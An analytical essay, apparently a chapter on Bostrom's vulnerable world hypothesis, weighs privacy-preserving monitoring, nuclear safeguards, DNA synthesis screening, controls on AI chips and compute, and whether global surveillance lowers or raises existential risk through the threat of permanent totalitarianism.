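| What happens after a coup? | A split key offers some protection if the shares are in different countries | Depends on safeguards that nobody has designed | Citizens may see abuses but be unable to stop them |
| Would it catch an unforeseen method? | Usually not | That is the aim, but no method exists yet | Only if someone notices and understands what they see |

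### Who controls the list

Apple's August 2021 plan to search for images of child sexual abuse shows why the first two questions matter. Before a phone uploaded photos to Apple's storage service, software on it would have compared them with a list of known illegal images. Engineers call this client-side scanning. Elaborate cryptography would have hidden the photos that did not match. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) objected in *Bugs in our Pockets* that only a policy decision would keep other material off such a list. A software update could extend the search to text, voice and video. The European Union had already included terrorism and organised crime among its reasons for wanting access to encrypted material.

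*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) replies that the risks are not unprecedented and do not make client-side scanning "axiomatically unwise", although some of them have no simple technical solution. It calls for democratic, informed debate about each use. This is reasonable where voters can reverse the decision, but it does not protect against a government that has stopped holding elections.

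SecureDNA's list is also secret, and its designers intended that no one should need to know everything on it. The possible abuse is limited, however, because a corrupt official could block someone's research but would learn nothing about that person's politics. A government that used the same method on private messages could find everyone who had shared a banned leaflet without reading any other message, which would be precise but still oppressive. Trask and colleagues accept that their tools are "morally agnostic".

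*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) examines how the public could check systems that compare private files with a secret list. One tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, someone could prove that they are old enough to enter a bar without showing their name, address or date of birth. The keeper of a secret list might prove in the same way that a particular newspaper article was not on it. But nobody could ask about every lawful document, so somebody independent would still have to inspect the list.

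### After a coup

Splitting a key protects people from a coup only if the new rulers cannot obtain enough shares. If five countries held one share each and any three shares were needed to use the key, a dictator who seized one country would have too few. Baum's team includes researchers from the United States, China, Europe and Israel, and it took no government money so that the project would remain internationally neutral. Under a world government, however, the same police could reach all the servers holding the shares.

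A national dictator could get around the cryptography without breaking it. A DNA manufacturer has to know what it is making for each customer, so the police could seize its records. The dictator could also take over the national biosafety authority, which would approve exemptions, and have it exempt the government's own laboratories. SecureDNA would still have a limited benefit, because its own servers would not become a worldwide archive of orders.

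The holders of the key could agree to destroy their shares if a coup began. With five shares and three required, any three holders could disable the system. But the world would then lose its protection during a crisis, and a terrorist might fake a coup to make the holders act.

Reciprocal transparency depends on people who can act on what they see. Schneier describes Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. A detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, who had secretly recorded the conversation on an MP3 player. Because a court was willing to hear the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges. Brin points out that judges throw out cases against people arrested for filming the police, but a dictator could replace the judges. Openness is therefore more useful for exposing a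 plot against a democracy than for removing a regime that has already taken power.

### An attack that nobody foresaw

Structured transparency works least well against new dangers, because someone must decide in advance what the system may look for. A narrow list protects privacy well but misses anything too different from its entries. SecureDNA partly avoids this by adding predicted variants of known hazards. Baum and colleagues calculate that the list could in theory grow to 10¹⁴ entries and still produce only about one random false alarm a month. They still expect screening to fail eventually as protein-design software improves.

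They also suggest keeping encrypted records of past orders and giving the keys to trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search old orders for a hazard nobody recognised at the time. This might deter an attacker who feared being identified, but it would do little against the apocalyptic residual. It would also create an archive that a new regime would want.

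Broader detection relies on software that learns what a category of dangerous material looks like. According to Abelson and colleagues, such software can recognise new images of a type it has been trained on, while matching against a list of known images finds only copies or near copies. In principle, secure computation could run the software on private data and reveal only the alarms. But somebody has to investigate the alarms and, as with the Panopticon, even a low false-alarm rate would give officials a reason to open millions of innocent messages a day. Whoever trained the software could also change what it looked for, which auditors would find much harder to detect than a new entry on a list.

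Even this software would need examples of the danger or something like it. To find an unfamiliar method, investigators would have to explore people's data without knowing what they were looking for, and rules that allowed this would also give a corrupt official an excuse to look at almost anything. Bostrom accepts that targeted measures can partly protect against a limited set of black balls. He argues that defending against all of them would need ubiquitous surveillance, though he leaves open whether the world should adopt it. Privacy-preserving systems are least likely to catch the same black balls that targeted measures miss.

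A possible compromise is to keep detection narrow and let several independent bodies widen it in an emergency. Suppose there are five, and each has a 90% chance of approving a necessary change within a day and a 10% chance of falling under the control of a would-be dictator. If all five must agree, the change has a 59% chance of passing in time, and the dictator has a one in 100,000 chance of controlling the vote. If three are enough, those chances rise to about 99% and 0.9%. These figures assume independence between the bodies, which would be hard to maintain under a single world government.

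The lower threshold might be acceptable for adding one pathogen to a list, since a dictator would gain little from it. Permission to read everyone's messages should require all five. But if a blogger published a simple recipe for mass destruction, as in Bostrom's scenario, the authorities might ask for that permission, and they might have only hours to get it.

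## Monitoring only the dangerous materials, laboratories and machines

If the blogger's readers could not get what the recipe required, the authorities would have much less reason to read everyone's messages. Governments can monitor essential materials and equipment without monitoring the public. They already do this for nuclear weapons, have begun to do it for synthetic DNA, and could do it for the computers that train AI. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures of this kind, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

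| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Custom-made DNA, and the skill to use it | The most advanced chips |
| Who inspects | The International Atomic Energy Agency | No international body; some DNA suppliers check their own orders | No international body; the United States restricts chip exports |
| What has slipped through | Iraq's secret programme; North Korea's bomb | The Soviet Biopreparat programme; suppliers that do not check | Smuggled chips |

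### Nuclear material

In an interview that Nielsen quotes, Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, said that someone with enough plutonium and explosives could buy the rest of a crude bomb in a hardware store. Monitoring should therefore focus on the plutonium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The treaty is much weaker than the Baruch Plan because it lets countries keep their own nuclear plants.

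The checks resemble a bank audit. A plant declares what it holds, and inspectors weigh and sample the material, then leave seals and cameras behind to watch it between visits. For each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer should be close to zero. The IAEA worries about losing a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. It sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At most sites a loss of that size would be obvious. But a large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and a 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants have to measure more often and rely more on the cameras.

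Safeguards leave nearly everyone alone and cost roughly $200 million a year. Bostrom's Panopticon would cost about $1.1 trillion at his suggested price, more than 5,000 times as much.

International nuclear inspections failed worst in Iraq, which worked secretly on enrichment in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors checked only the material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed the programme, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take swabs of dust that can reveal traces of enrichment. Countries may choose whether to accept it.

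Inspectors can also find a violation and be unable to stop it. They found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium declaration in 1992, but nobody forced the country to comply. It left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

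President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. Safeguards are only part of the reason, since bombs are expensive and many countries rely on American protection instead. For a Type-1 vulnerability, it matters more that terrorists still have no nuclear weapons.

### A biological weapons treaty without inspectors

This kind of accounting would not work for bacteria because, unlike plutonium, they multiply. Someone who steals a few cells can grow as many as they like. The equipment is also hard to judge, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

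The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 members but no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then violated it on an enormous scale. Besides its military laboratories, such as the one in Sverdlovsk, it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments understood its size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. When British and American experts toured several sites in 1991, their hosts said the work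 was defensive. The following year, President Yeltsin admitted that it had been an offensive weapons programme.

An insider exposed what satellites and spies had largely missed for fifteen years, which supports Bostrom's suggestion to protect whistleblowers better. Inspectors might have helped too, though they would have found Biopreparat hard to expose because it had real medicines to show them.

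Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. Members are now discussing verification again. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the working group had only five days of negotiation left after its August 2026 session to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027. It had made progress on a body to review scientific developments, but delegates still disagreed about trade. Some wanted easier access to materials for peaceful work, and others wanted to keep the right to restrict exports.

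### DNA orders

Without inspectors, the best option may be to monitor the companies that make DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a sequence on a computer into physical genetic material. The danger was clear by 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. Companies then developed their own screening software, years before the American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

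A DNA supplier compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. Software such as SecureDNA can do this without revealing the order. If an order matches, the supplier checks who the customer is and what the order is for before deciding whether to fill it. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business.

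On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which will be in full force by October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
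- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, must test the screening software instead of taking suppliers' word for it.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

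However, the policy does not bind people who take no federal money, and they carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. This idea has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and by leaders of companies that make DNA, among others.

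*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes experts who welcome the policy but point out further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins says many older benchtop machines will stay in use because the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. She adds that biologists can alter organisms without ordering any DNA. NIST may also lack the money to do its part.

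Other countries mostly do less. Britain has voluntary guidance. The European Union is considering compulsory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and expects to adopt it in 2027. China and India have no national policy, though some large Chinese suppliers say they screen. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

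Mehta and Hopkins hope that American rules will spread through trade. American buyers account for 30–40% of the market, and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them, so the rules might affect about half of the world's orders. An attacker could still order from a supplier that doesn't follow the rules.

Sentinel Bio, a funder of this work, has set a higher target (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). By 2030 it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of 700 suppliers screened, 140 would not, so its plan also includes keeping attackers unsure which suppliers do not screen.

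Screening can still add a step that an attacker has to complete, and it would probably stop many amateurs. It would do little against a government like the Soviet one, which could make its own DNA.

### AI chips and data centres

AI developers also depend on scarce chips, and training the most capable systems takes tens of thousands of them, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of these advanced chips, with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. A huge data centre is also much harder for a government to conceal than a laboratory.

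The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if developers build it with present methods. In 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10²². GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times the upper limit to train, according to outside estimates. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (a leading chip in 2023) and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

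The threshold is 16 chips because someone hiding a group that small could not quickly do much harm with it. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that in practice, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach the banned amount of computation.

Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

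1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the AI model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. They repeat small parts of the declared run to check that it really produces those fingerprints.

Because a forbidden run has to be large, inspectors need to check only a sample of chips. If the run used 1% of a country's registered chips and left evidence on each of them, inspecting 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one that was used. Sampling 1% of the population, however, would miss a lone attacker with a virus 99% of the time.

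The calculation covers only registered chips, and officials starting a register today would have to find many that have already been smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls, with a central estimate of 140,000.

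No international body can inspect AI data centres yet. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to the IAEA. It could help during a crisis, but it gives neither country a way to check what the other is training. MIRI's draft concedes that the political will for its treaty does not yet exist.

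### Giving up some research and speeding up the rest

Controls on materials last longer if nobody invents a way around them. Bostrom calls giving up a technology "relinquishment" and rejects it as a general policy because it is unrealistic and would mean permanent stagnation.

Selective restraint is more promising. Bostrom gives the example of laser isotope separation, which uses lasers to enrich uranium and could make enrichment plants smaller and harder to find. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would justify that risk, and would prefer enrichment to become more difficult. An American company is trying to commercialise the technology.

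In July 2026 the American government tried restraint in biology by banning federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, with serious consequences for society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the rules can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of agents. In an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, calls some categories of research "too risky to pursue". But the ban, like the DNA policy, depends on federal money, so a private company or another country could still do the research.

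Scientists sometimes stop dangerous research voluntarily. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such cells, called on others not to create them. They thought the cells were at least a decade away, so their warning came while few people had both the skill and the money to pursue the work anyway.

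Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters even if people will eventually develop every possible one. Suppose a new weapon is due in ten years and a defence against it in fifteen, and the chance of a catastrophic attack while people are undefended is 2% a year. The risk over those five years is almost 10%. If restraint delayed the weapon by two years and extra funding brought the defence forward by two, the gap would be one year and the risk 2%.

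Bostrom would discourage work on biological weapons and on methods that let individuals alter the climate. He would speed up work on disease monitoring, air filters and ways to detect secret weapons programmes. This helps only if a good defence is possible, and he warns that for some weapons attackers may keep the advantage however far technology advances.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a similar idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "differential". He wants faster progress in technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone else control over them, such as secure software, vaccines and cleaner indoor air.

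Defences such as air filters might replace some surveillance. If each infected person infects three others, an epidemic grows quickly. If cleaner air prevented 40% of those infections and rapid testing prevented half of the rest, each person would infect an average of 0.9 others and the outbreak would shrink. These measures would work even if nobody knew who had released the virus or had predicted which virus it would be.

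Buterin's 2025 update, *d/acc: one year later*, goes further on AI. He first proposes making developers, companies and users legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two during a dangerous period. Large AI machines would need weekly permission from three international bodies. Permission would have to cover all the machines or none, so the bodies couldn't switch off a rival's machines and leave an ally's running. The scheme would not affect machines built without the lock that enforces it.

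Nielsen observes that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has worked out how to make markets favour protective technology. A company that makes everyone safer cannot charge everyone who benefits. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm they cause, like a carbon tax on polluters, but nobody knows how to price a catastrophe that has not happened.

All these policies require someone to know which technologies are dangerous, and Ćirković proposes a map of technologies to identify them. He compares Bostrom's pessimism about relinquishment to giving up on a broken car because it has thousands of parts. A good mechanic has a rough mental map of the parts and knows which ones tend to fail. Ćirković cites methods already used in the aerospace industry, in which analysts rate technologies on several criteria, allow for uncertainty in each rating, and combine the ratings into a ranking. He says sceptics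 have the burden of proving that a full map is impossible.

Mechanics, however, learn from broken cars, whereas nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by its own technology. The mirror-life scientists did roughly what Ćirković recommends for one branch of biology, but they had a specific design to analyse. A detailed map of every dangerous branch would be extremely useful to the apocalyptic residual, so its owners would have to keep parts of it secret, and some scientists who needed the warnings would not get them.

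### When the ingredients are everywhere

Bostrom objects that targeted controls cover only some dangers and may not last. He is right about the extreme case of "easy nukes", because no inspectorate could account for all the world's glass and metal.

Controls can weaken long before an ingredient becomes that common. The Norwegian extremist Anders Breivik registered a farming company in 2009, and in 2011 he used it to buy fertiliser for the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo. The European Union has since restricted the public's access to the most dangerous kinds, and sellers must report suspicious purchases. But farmers still need fertiliser, so a seller has to judge the buyer's intentions. Controlling an ingredient depends more on watching people as the number of honest buyers grows.

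Nuclear safeguards are the furthest from that point. Laser enrichment might eventually fit into an ordinary warehouse, and inspectors would then want to know who was buying the lasers and which buildings were using unusual amounts of electricity. But a bomb would still require several tonnes of natural uranium, which inspectors could track.

Biology is much closer to wider surveillance. The new American policy already requires approved software in laboratories to authorise what a machine makes. If old machines and other methods let enough people avoid screening, governments might start monitoring laboratory staff, and then amateurs working at home. Bostrom suggests licences for amateurs. According to 王, Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparations. These defences would reduce the pressure for wider surveillance if they worked against the pathogen in question.

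For AI, better training methods would make monitoring machines less effective. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, which is close to some published estimates, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. The 16 unregistered chips could then train it in about a week. MIRI's draft would therefore also prohibit research that makes training much more efficient. To enforce that, inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as machines, and ideas are much easier to hide than data centres. Inspectors might watch thousands of people at first, but that number would grow as the necessary knowledge spread.

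The objection that a control may be temporary is weaker, because a temporary control can still be useful. Nuclear safeguards have been useful for more than half a century, and even ten years might be long enough to develop a vaccine or negotiate a treaty. Inspectors could also track the price of benchtop machines, or the smallest group of chips that can train a dangerous system, to see when a control is weakening and give governments years to prepare. They couldn't give that warning if the threat came from a sudden discovery that needed only household materials.

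## Does global control lower or raise total risk?

Controls on materials and machines become less effective as a weapon's ingredients become common, and eventually only watching people would still work. Even then, universal surveillance and a world authority would have to prevent more existential risk than they created. Bostrom left others to make that comparison, which requires measuring both dangers on the same scale.

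### Comparing the two dangers

Three quantities matter:

- *a* is how far control would reduce the probability of civilizational devastation.
- *f* is the share of the prevented devastations that would have been existential, because humanity would have died out or never recovered.
- *b* is how far control would increase the probability of permanent totalitarianism.

Control lowers existential risk only if

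f × a > b

Suppose, for illustration, that control would cut the chance of devastation this century from 15% to 5%, so *a* is 10 percentage points, and that 5% of the prevented devastations would have been existential. Control then removes half a percentage point of existential risk. If it adds more than half a point to the risk of permanent totalitarianism, it raises existential risk overall. Even then, if each devastation would have killed 15% of the world's people, the 10-point reduction would save 120 million lives on average.

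Global control can both lower and raise total risk because Bostrom set his threshold for the disasters it is meant to prevent well below extinction. If a disaster killed 1.2 billion people, the nearly 7 billion survivors might rebuild, but a permanent tyranny would by definition allow no recovery.

The table shows how many points control could add to the risk of permanent totalitarianism before it raised existential risk overall.

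| Fall in the chance of devastation | 1% of devastations existential | 5% existential | 20% existential | All existential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 10 points | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 30 points | 0.3 | 1.5 | 6 | 30 |

The last column corresponds to Bostrom's stricter version of the hypothesis, the x-VWH, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. The acceptable risk of tyranny is far higher in this column, but only if there is that much existential danger. Someone who believes that control would lower the risk of devastation by 10 points can't assume that it would lower the risk of extinction by as much.

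Even a small chance that the x-VWH is true can account for most of the risk that control is expected to remove. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the first example and gives a 10% chance to a much worse world, in which the x-VWH is true and control would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by 50 percentage points. On average, control then removes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 50, or about 5.5 points, nearly all of it from the worse world. With a 1% chance of the worse world, the average falls to about one point. The existential case for control therefore depends mostly on the x-VWH, which Bostrom sets aside for most of his paper. Even a 5.5-point reduction would be too small if control brought anything like the 25% risk that Caplan guessed for a world with a single country.

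The calculation is different for people who care only about those alive today. Each extra percentage point of risk of permanent totalitarianism means that, on average, another 80 million living people end up under it. If that fate were as bad as death, saving 120 million lives, as in the first example, would justify up to 1.5 points of extra risk. If it were half as bad, saving them would justify up to 3 points. So if control adds between 0.5 and 3 points of risk, it could be good for the present generation but bad for humanity's long-term future.

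Nobody knows any of the three quantities, and *f* is especially hard to estimate because it depends on whether survivors would rebuild and on which attacks control would stop. If surveillance caught amateurs with crude weapons more often than well-funded groups with deadly ones, the disasters it prevented would be the ones humanity was most likely to recover from.

Control could also cause devastation. Bostrom concedes in his notes that each of his remedies might in theory make civilization more vulnerable. For example, global coordination might make effective national policing less likely, and leaders who could watch everyone might take either more or fewer foolish risks with new technologies. He also considers rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today the killing would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but AI police could suppress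 the revolts and robots could replace the lost workers. He thinks these machines would often remove the motive for killing too, since the ruler would already be safe and rich. This is somewhat reassuring about greedy or frightened rulers, but less so about ideological ones such as the Nazis, who kept killing Jews when Germany badly needed their labour.

### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom takes a limited position on worldwide surveillance, though critics often call him an advocate of it and his defenders say he only analyses it. He says the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a real reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that people who had overlooked this reason should now view both more favourably. But he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, because other strong considerations lie outside his paper.

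Bostrom says that the reason for governments to watch everyone is roughly as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable, so a small chance of a black ball gives a small reason. Some critics read him as saying that even a small chance requires such surveillance. Critics also quote his statement that it would be unacceptable for even one state to fail to monitor and control its citizens continuously. That statement is about a hypothetical biological weapon so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions, and he allows for any other mechanism that would prevent such use equally reliably.

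His argument also supports only limited powers. Police would need to stop acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as the destruction of a city, but would not need to enforce the majority's views on religion or sex. He lists an intolerant majority among the dangers of surveillance. The distinction is clear in principle, but police could use the same cameras for both purposes.

Bostrom is partly responsible for the misreadings. In his paper's summary, he writes that civilization "would need" ubiquitous surveillance to have a general defence against weapons that anyone could make, and readers can easily miss how important the word "general" is. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. In terms of the sum above, he gives reasons to think that *a* could be large and leaves *b* for someone else to estimate. That is legitimate in a paper, but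 a government that acted on it would be acting without an estimate of *b*.

### Building the system in calm or in panic

In one of two replies to the worry about totalitarianism, Bostrom says that *b* might be negative, because a careful system built in calm times could pre-empt a cruder one built in a crisis.

Suppose a surveillance system built in panic has a 10% chance of leading to permanent totalitarianism, and one built carefully has a 2% chance. Suppose also that every crisis leads to a system built in panic unless a careful one already exists. The careful system might survive a crisis intact, or a frightened government might remove its safeguards and make it as dangerous as one built in panic. The table gives the resulting risk of permanent totalitarianism.

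| Chance of a crisis | No careful system | Careful system whose safeguards always hold | Careful system whose safeguards fail in half of crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 60% | 6% | 2% | 4.4% |

If the safeguards always hold, building early reduces the risk of tyranny whenever a crisis is more than 20% likely. If they fail in half of crises, that threshold rises to 33%. The argument is therefore sound for someone who expects a crisis and trusts the safeguards, but it weakens quickly as they become less sure of either.

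It also assumes that the careful system covers the countries that would otherwise panic. A well-designed system in Norway would not stop a frightened government elsewhere from building a bad one. Bostrom admits that it might even encourage one, because a system that works as intended could inspire imitations that lack its democratic safeguards. He adds that someone could subvert a well-intentioned project during construction, and that its flaws might appear only after a period of normal use.

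His other reply is that even if surveillance made totalitarianism somewhat more likely, the extra risk "might be worth accepting" in return for a general defence against Type-1 threats. For someone who gives priority to preventing existential catastrophe, the risk is worth accepting only if f × a exceeds b, which he doesn't try to show. Someone who gives more weight to people alive today could accept a larger risk, as the earlier figures show. Bostrom also mentions other benefits, including less crime, fewer wars, more trade and perhaps more help for the world's poor. These could greatly improve ordinary welfare, but apart from preventing great-power wars, they would probably have little effect on existential risk.

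### The Ye Wenjie effect

Ćirković thinks repression would increase the number of attackers, which the sum so far has treated as fixed. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

Ye is an astrophysics student who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, but later recruit her to a secret military radio base because of her talent. There she receives a message from another planet warning humanity not to reply. By then she despises the human race, so she replies and invites the aliens to invade. She murders her husband and her superior to keep the secret, and goes on to lead a terrorist organisation that supports the invasion.

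Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Some people absorb a regime's contempt for life, as the Spanish fascists did when they adopted the slogan "Long live death!" Others are victims of the regime who lose all sympathy for humanity. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually becomes totalitarian, creates more people who want to destroy the world, and so seems to justify more surveillance.

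If repression creates more attackers, its effect on total risk depends on what share of attacks the police stop. If they stop 99%, repression would have to multiply the number of attackers by more than 100 before more attacks succeeded than with no system. If they stop only half, more than doubling the number would be enough. The early years could therefore be the worst, since people might resent the cameras immediately, while the system would take years to become reliable.

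Preventive arrests could have a particularly large effect. Bostrom mentions the possibility of imprisoning anyone who, based on unreliable indicators, has more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. With 8,000 real plotters, the authorities might imprison about 800,000 innocent people. If each had ten close friends and relatives, and one in 1,000 of these people became willing to attack, the policy would create 8,000 new attackers and double the residual.

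Bostrom's reasoning, though, implies that doubling the residual would do limited harm. If halving it would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it would raise the risk by a similarly modest amount. This holds only where thousands of people are already willing and able to attack. If the world had a single capable attacker in a century, creating a second would nearly double the danger. Ćirković's warning therefore matters most in the less extreme cases, where universal surveillance is also hardest to justify.

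Ćirković uses a novel as his scenario and gives no data on real attackers. Even in the novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire who turned against humanity out of radical environmentalism, not because of a regime. Among real attackers, Aum Shinrikyo and Anders Breivik both came from democracies, Japan and Norway. But the economist Alan Krueger reported in *What Makes a Terrorist* (2007) that international terrorists were more likely to come from countries with few civil liberties. Most of those terrorists had political aims and did not want to end civilization, so his finding supports Ćirković's argument only indirectly.

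The story suggests that the effect could do most damage in places like the secret military base where Ye gets her chance, which governments would want to exempt from ordinary monitoring. A regime that mistreated its scientists and then needed their skills might give them the means of destruction when they already had a motive to use it.

Ćirković recommends research on deradicalisation and policies that make societies less prone to totalitarianism. He hopes that extremists who oppose a totalitarian government will often be easier to deradicalise, because their opposition may reflect sound moral judgement. He accepts that these measures would not eliminate the residual, but thinks they could buy time. He also allows that totalitarian states might be good at stopping Type-2b disasters, since intrusive surveillance would detect slow damage by many people. That seems too generous, because the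 Soviet government knew that irrigation was draining the Aral Sea and continued because it wanted the cotton.

### The Fragile World Hypothesis

A civilization could also collapse without a black ball or an attacker. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that a shock large enough to bring them all down becomes almost certain. Each invention could be harmless or useful on its own, and the danger would come from how they depend on one another.

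Manheim replaces the urn with a robot searching a landscape for rewards. The robot might fall into a trap, which corresponds to drawing a black ball. But it might also dig so much that the ground gives way, even in a landscape without traps. Civilization could therefore be unsafe even if no single technology could destroy it.

He illustrates the problem with a simple model. If a system needs every one of its N parts, and part *i* has a probability Fᵢ of failing, the probability that the system fails is

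1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − F_N)

With 50 parts that each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, the system has a 39% chance of failing. With 100 parts, the chance is 63%. The model overstates the risk because real systems have spare parts and substitutes, but Manheim argues that modern economies have been losing them. A traditional family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may depend on satellites, imported chips, remote servers and ordering software, and a failure in any of these could affect thousands of farms at once.

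Manheim states three assumptions that could turn out to be false:

- In at least one critical field, such as agriculture or communications, new technology continues to favour efficiency over resilience.
- Society doesn't become so rich that it can easily afford spare capacity everywhere.
- Some weaknesses remain hard to find before they cause a failure.

The third assumption is the most important, because people can protect themselves fairly easily against a failure they foresee. Engineers have made computer networks very reliable, so technology need not become fragile. However, engineers plan for the faults they expect and often remove protection that seems unnecessary. The hypothesis seems plausible as a warning, but "almost certain" is much too strong for an argument with three open assumptions and no estimate of how quickly fragility is growing.

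Manheim says some of his conclusions are the opposite of Bostrom's. A camera on every citizen would be of little use against the danger he describes, because nobody would be committing a crime. A world authority could help by requiring food reserves and backup systems, which competing firms have little reason to pay for. But a worldwide surveillance network would itself be a large, complicated system that everyone's safety depended on, and its failures would be hard to foresee.

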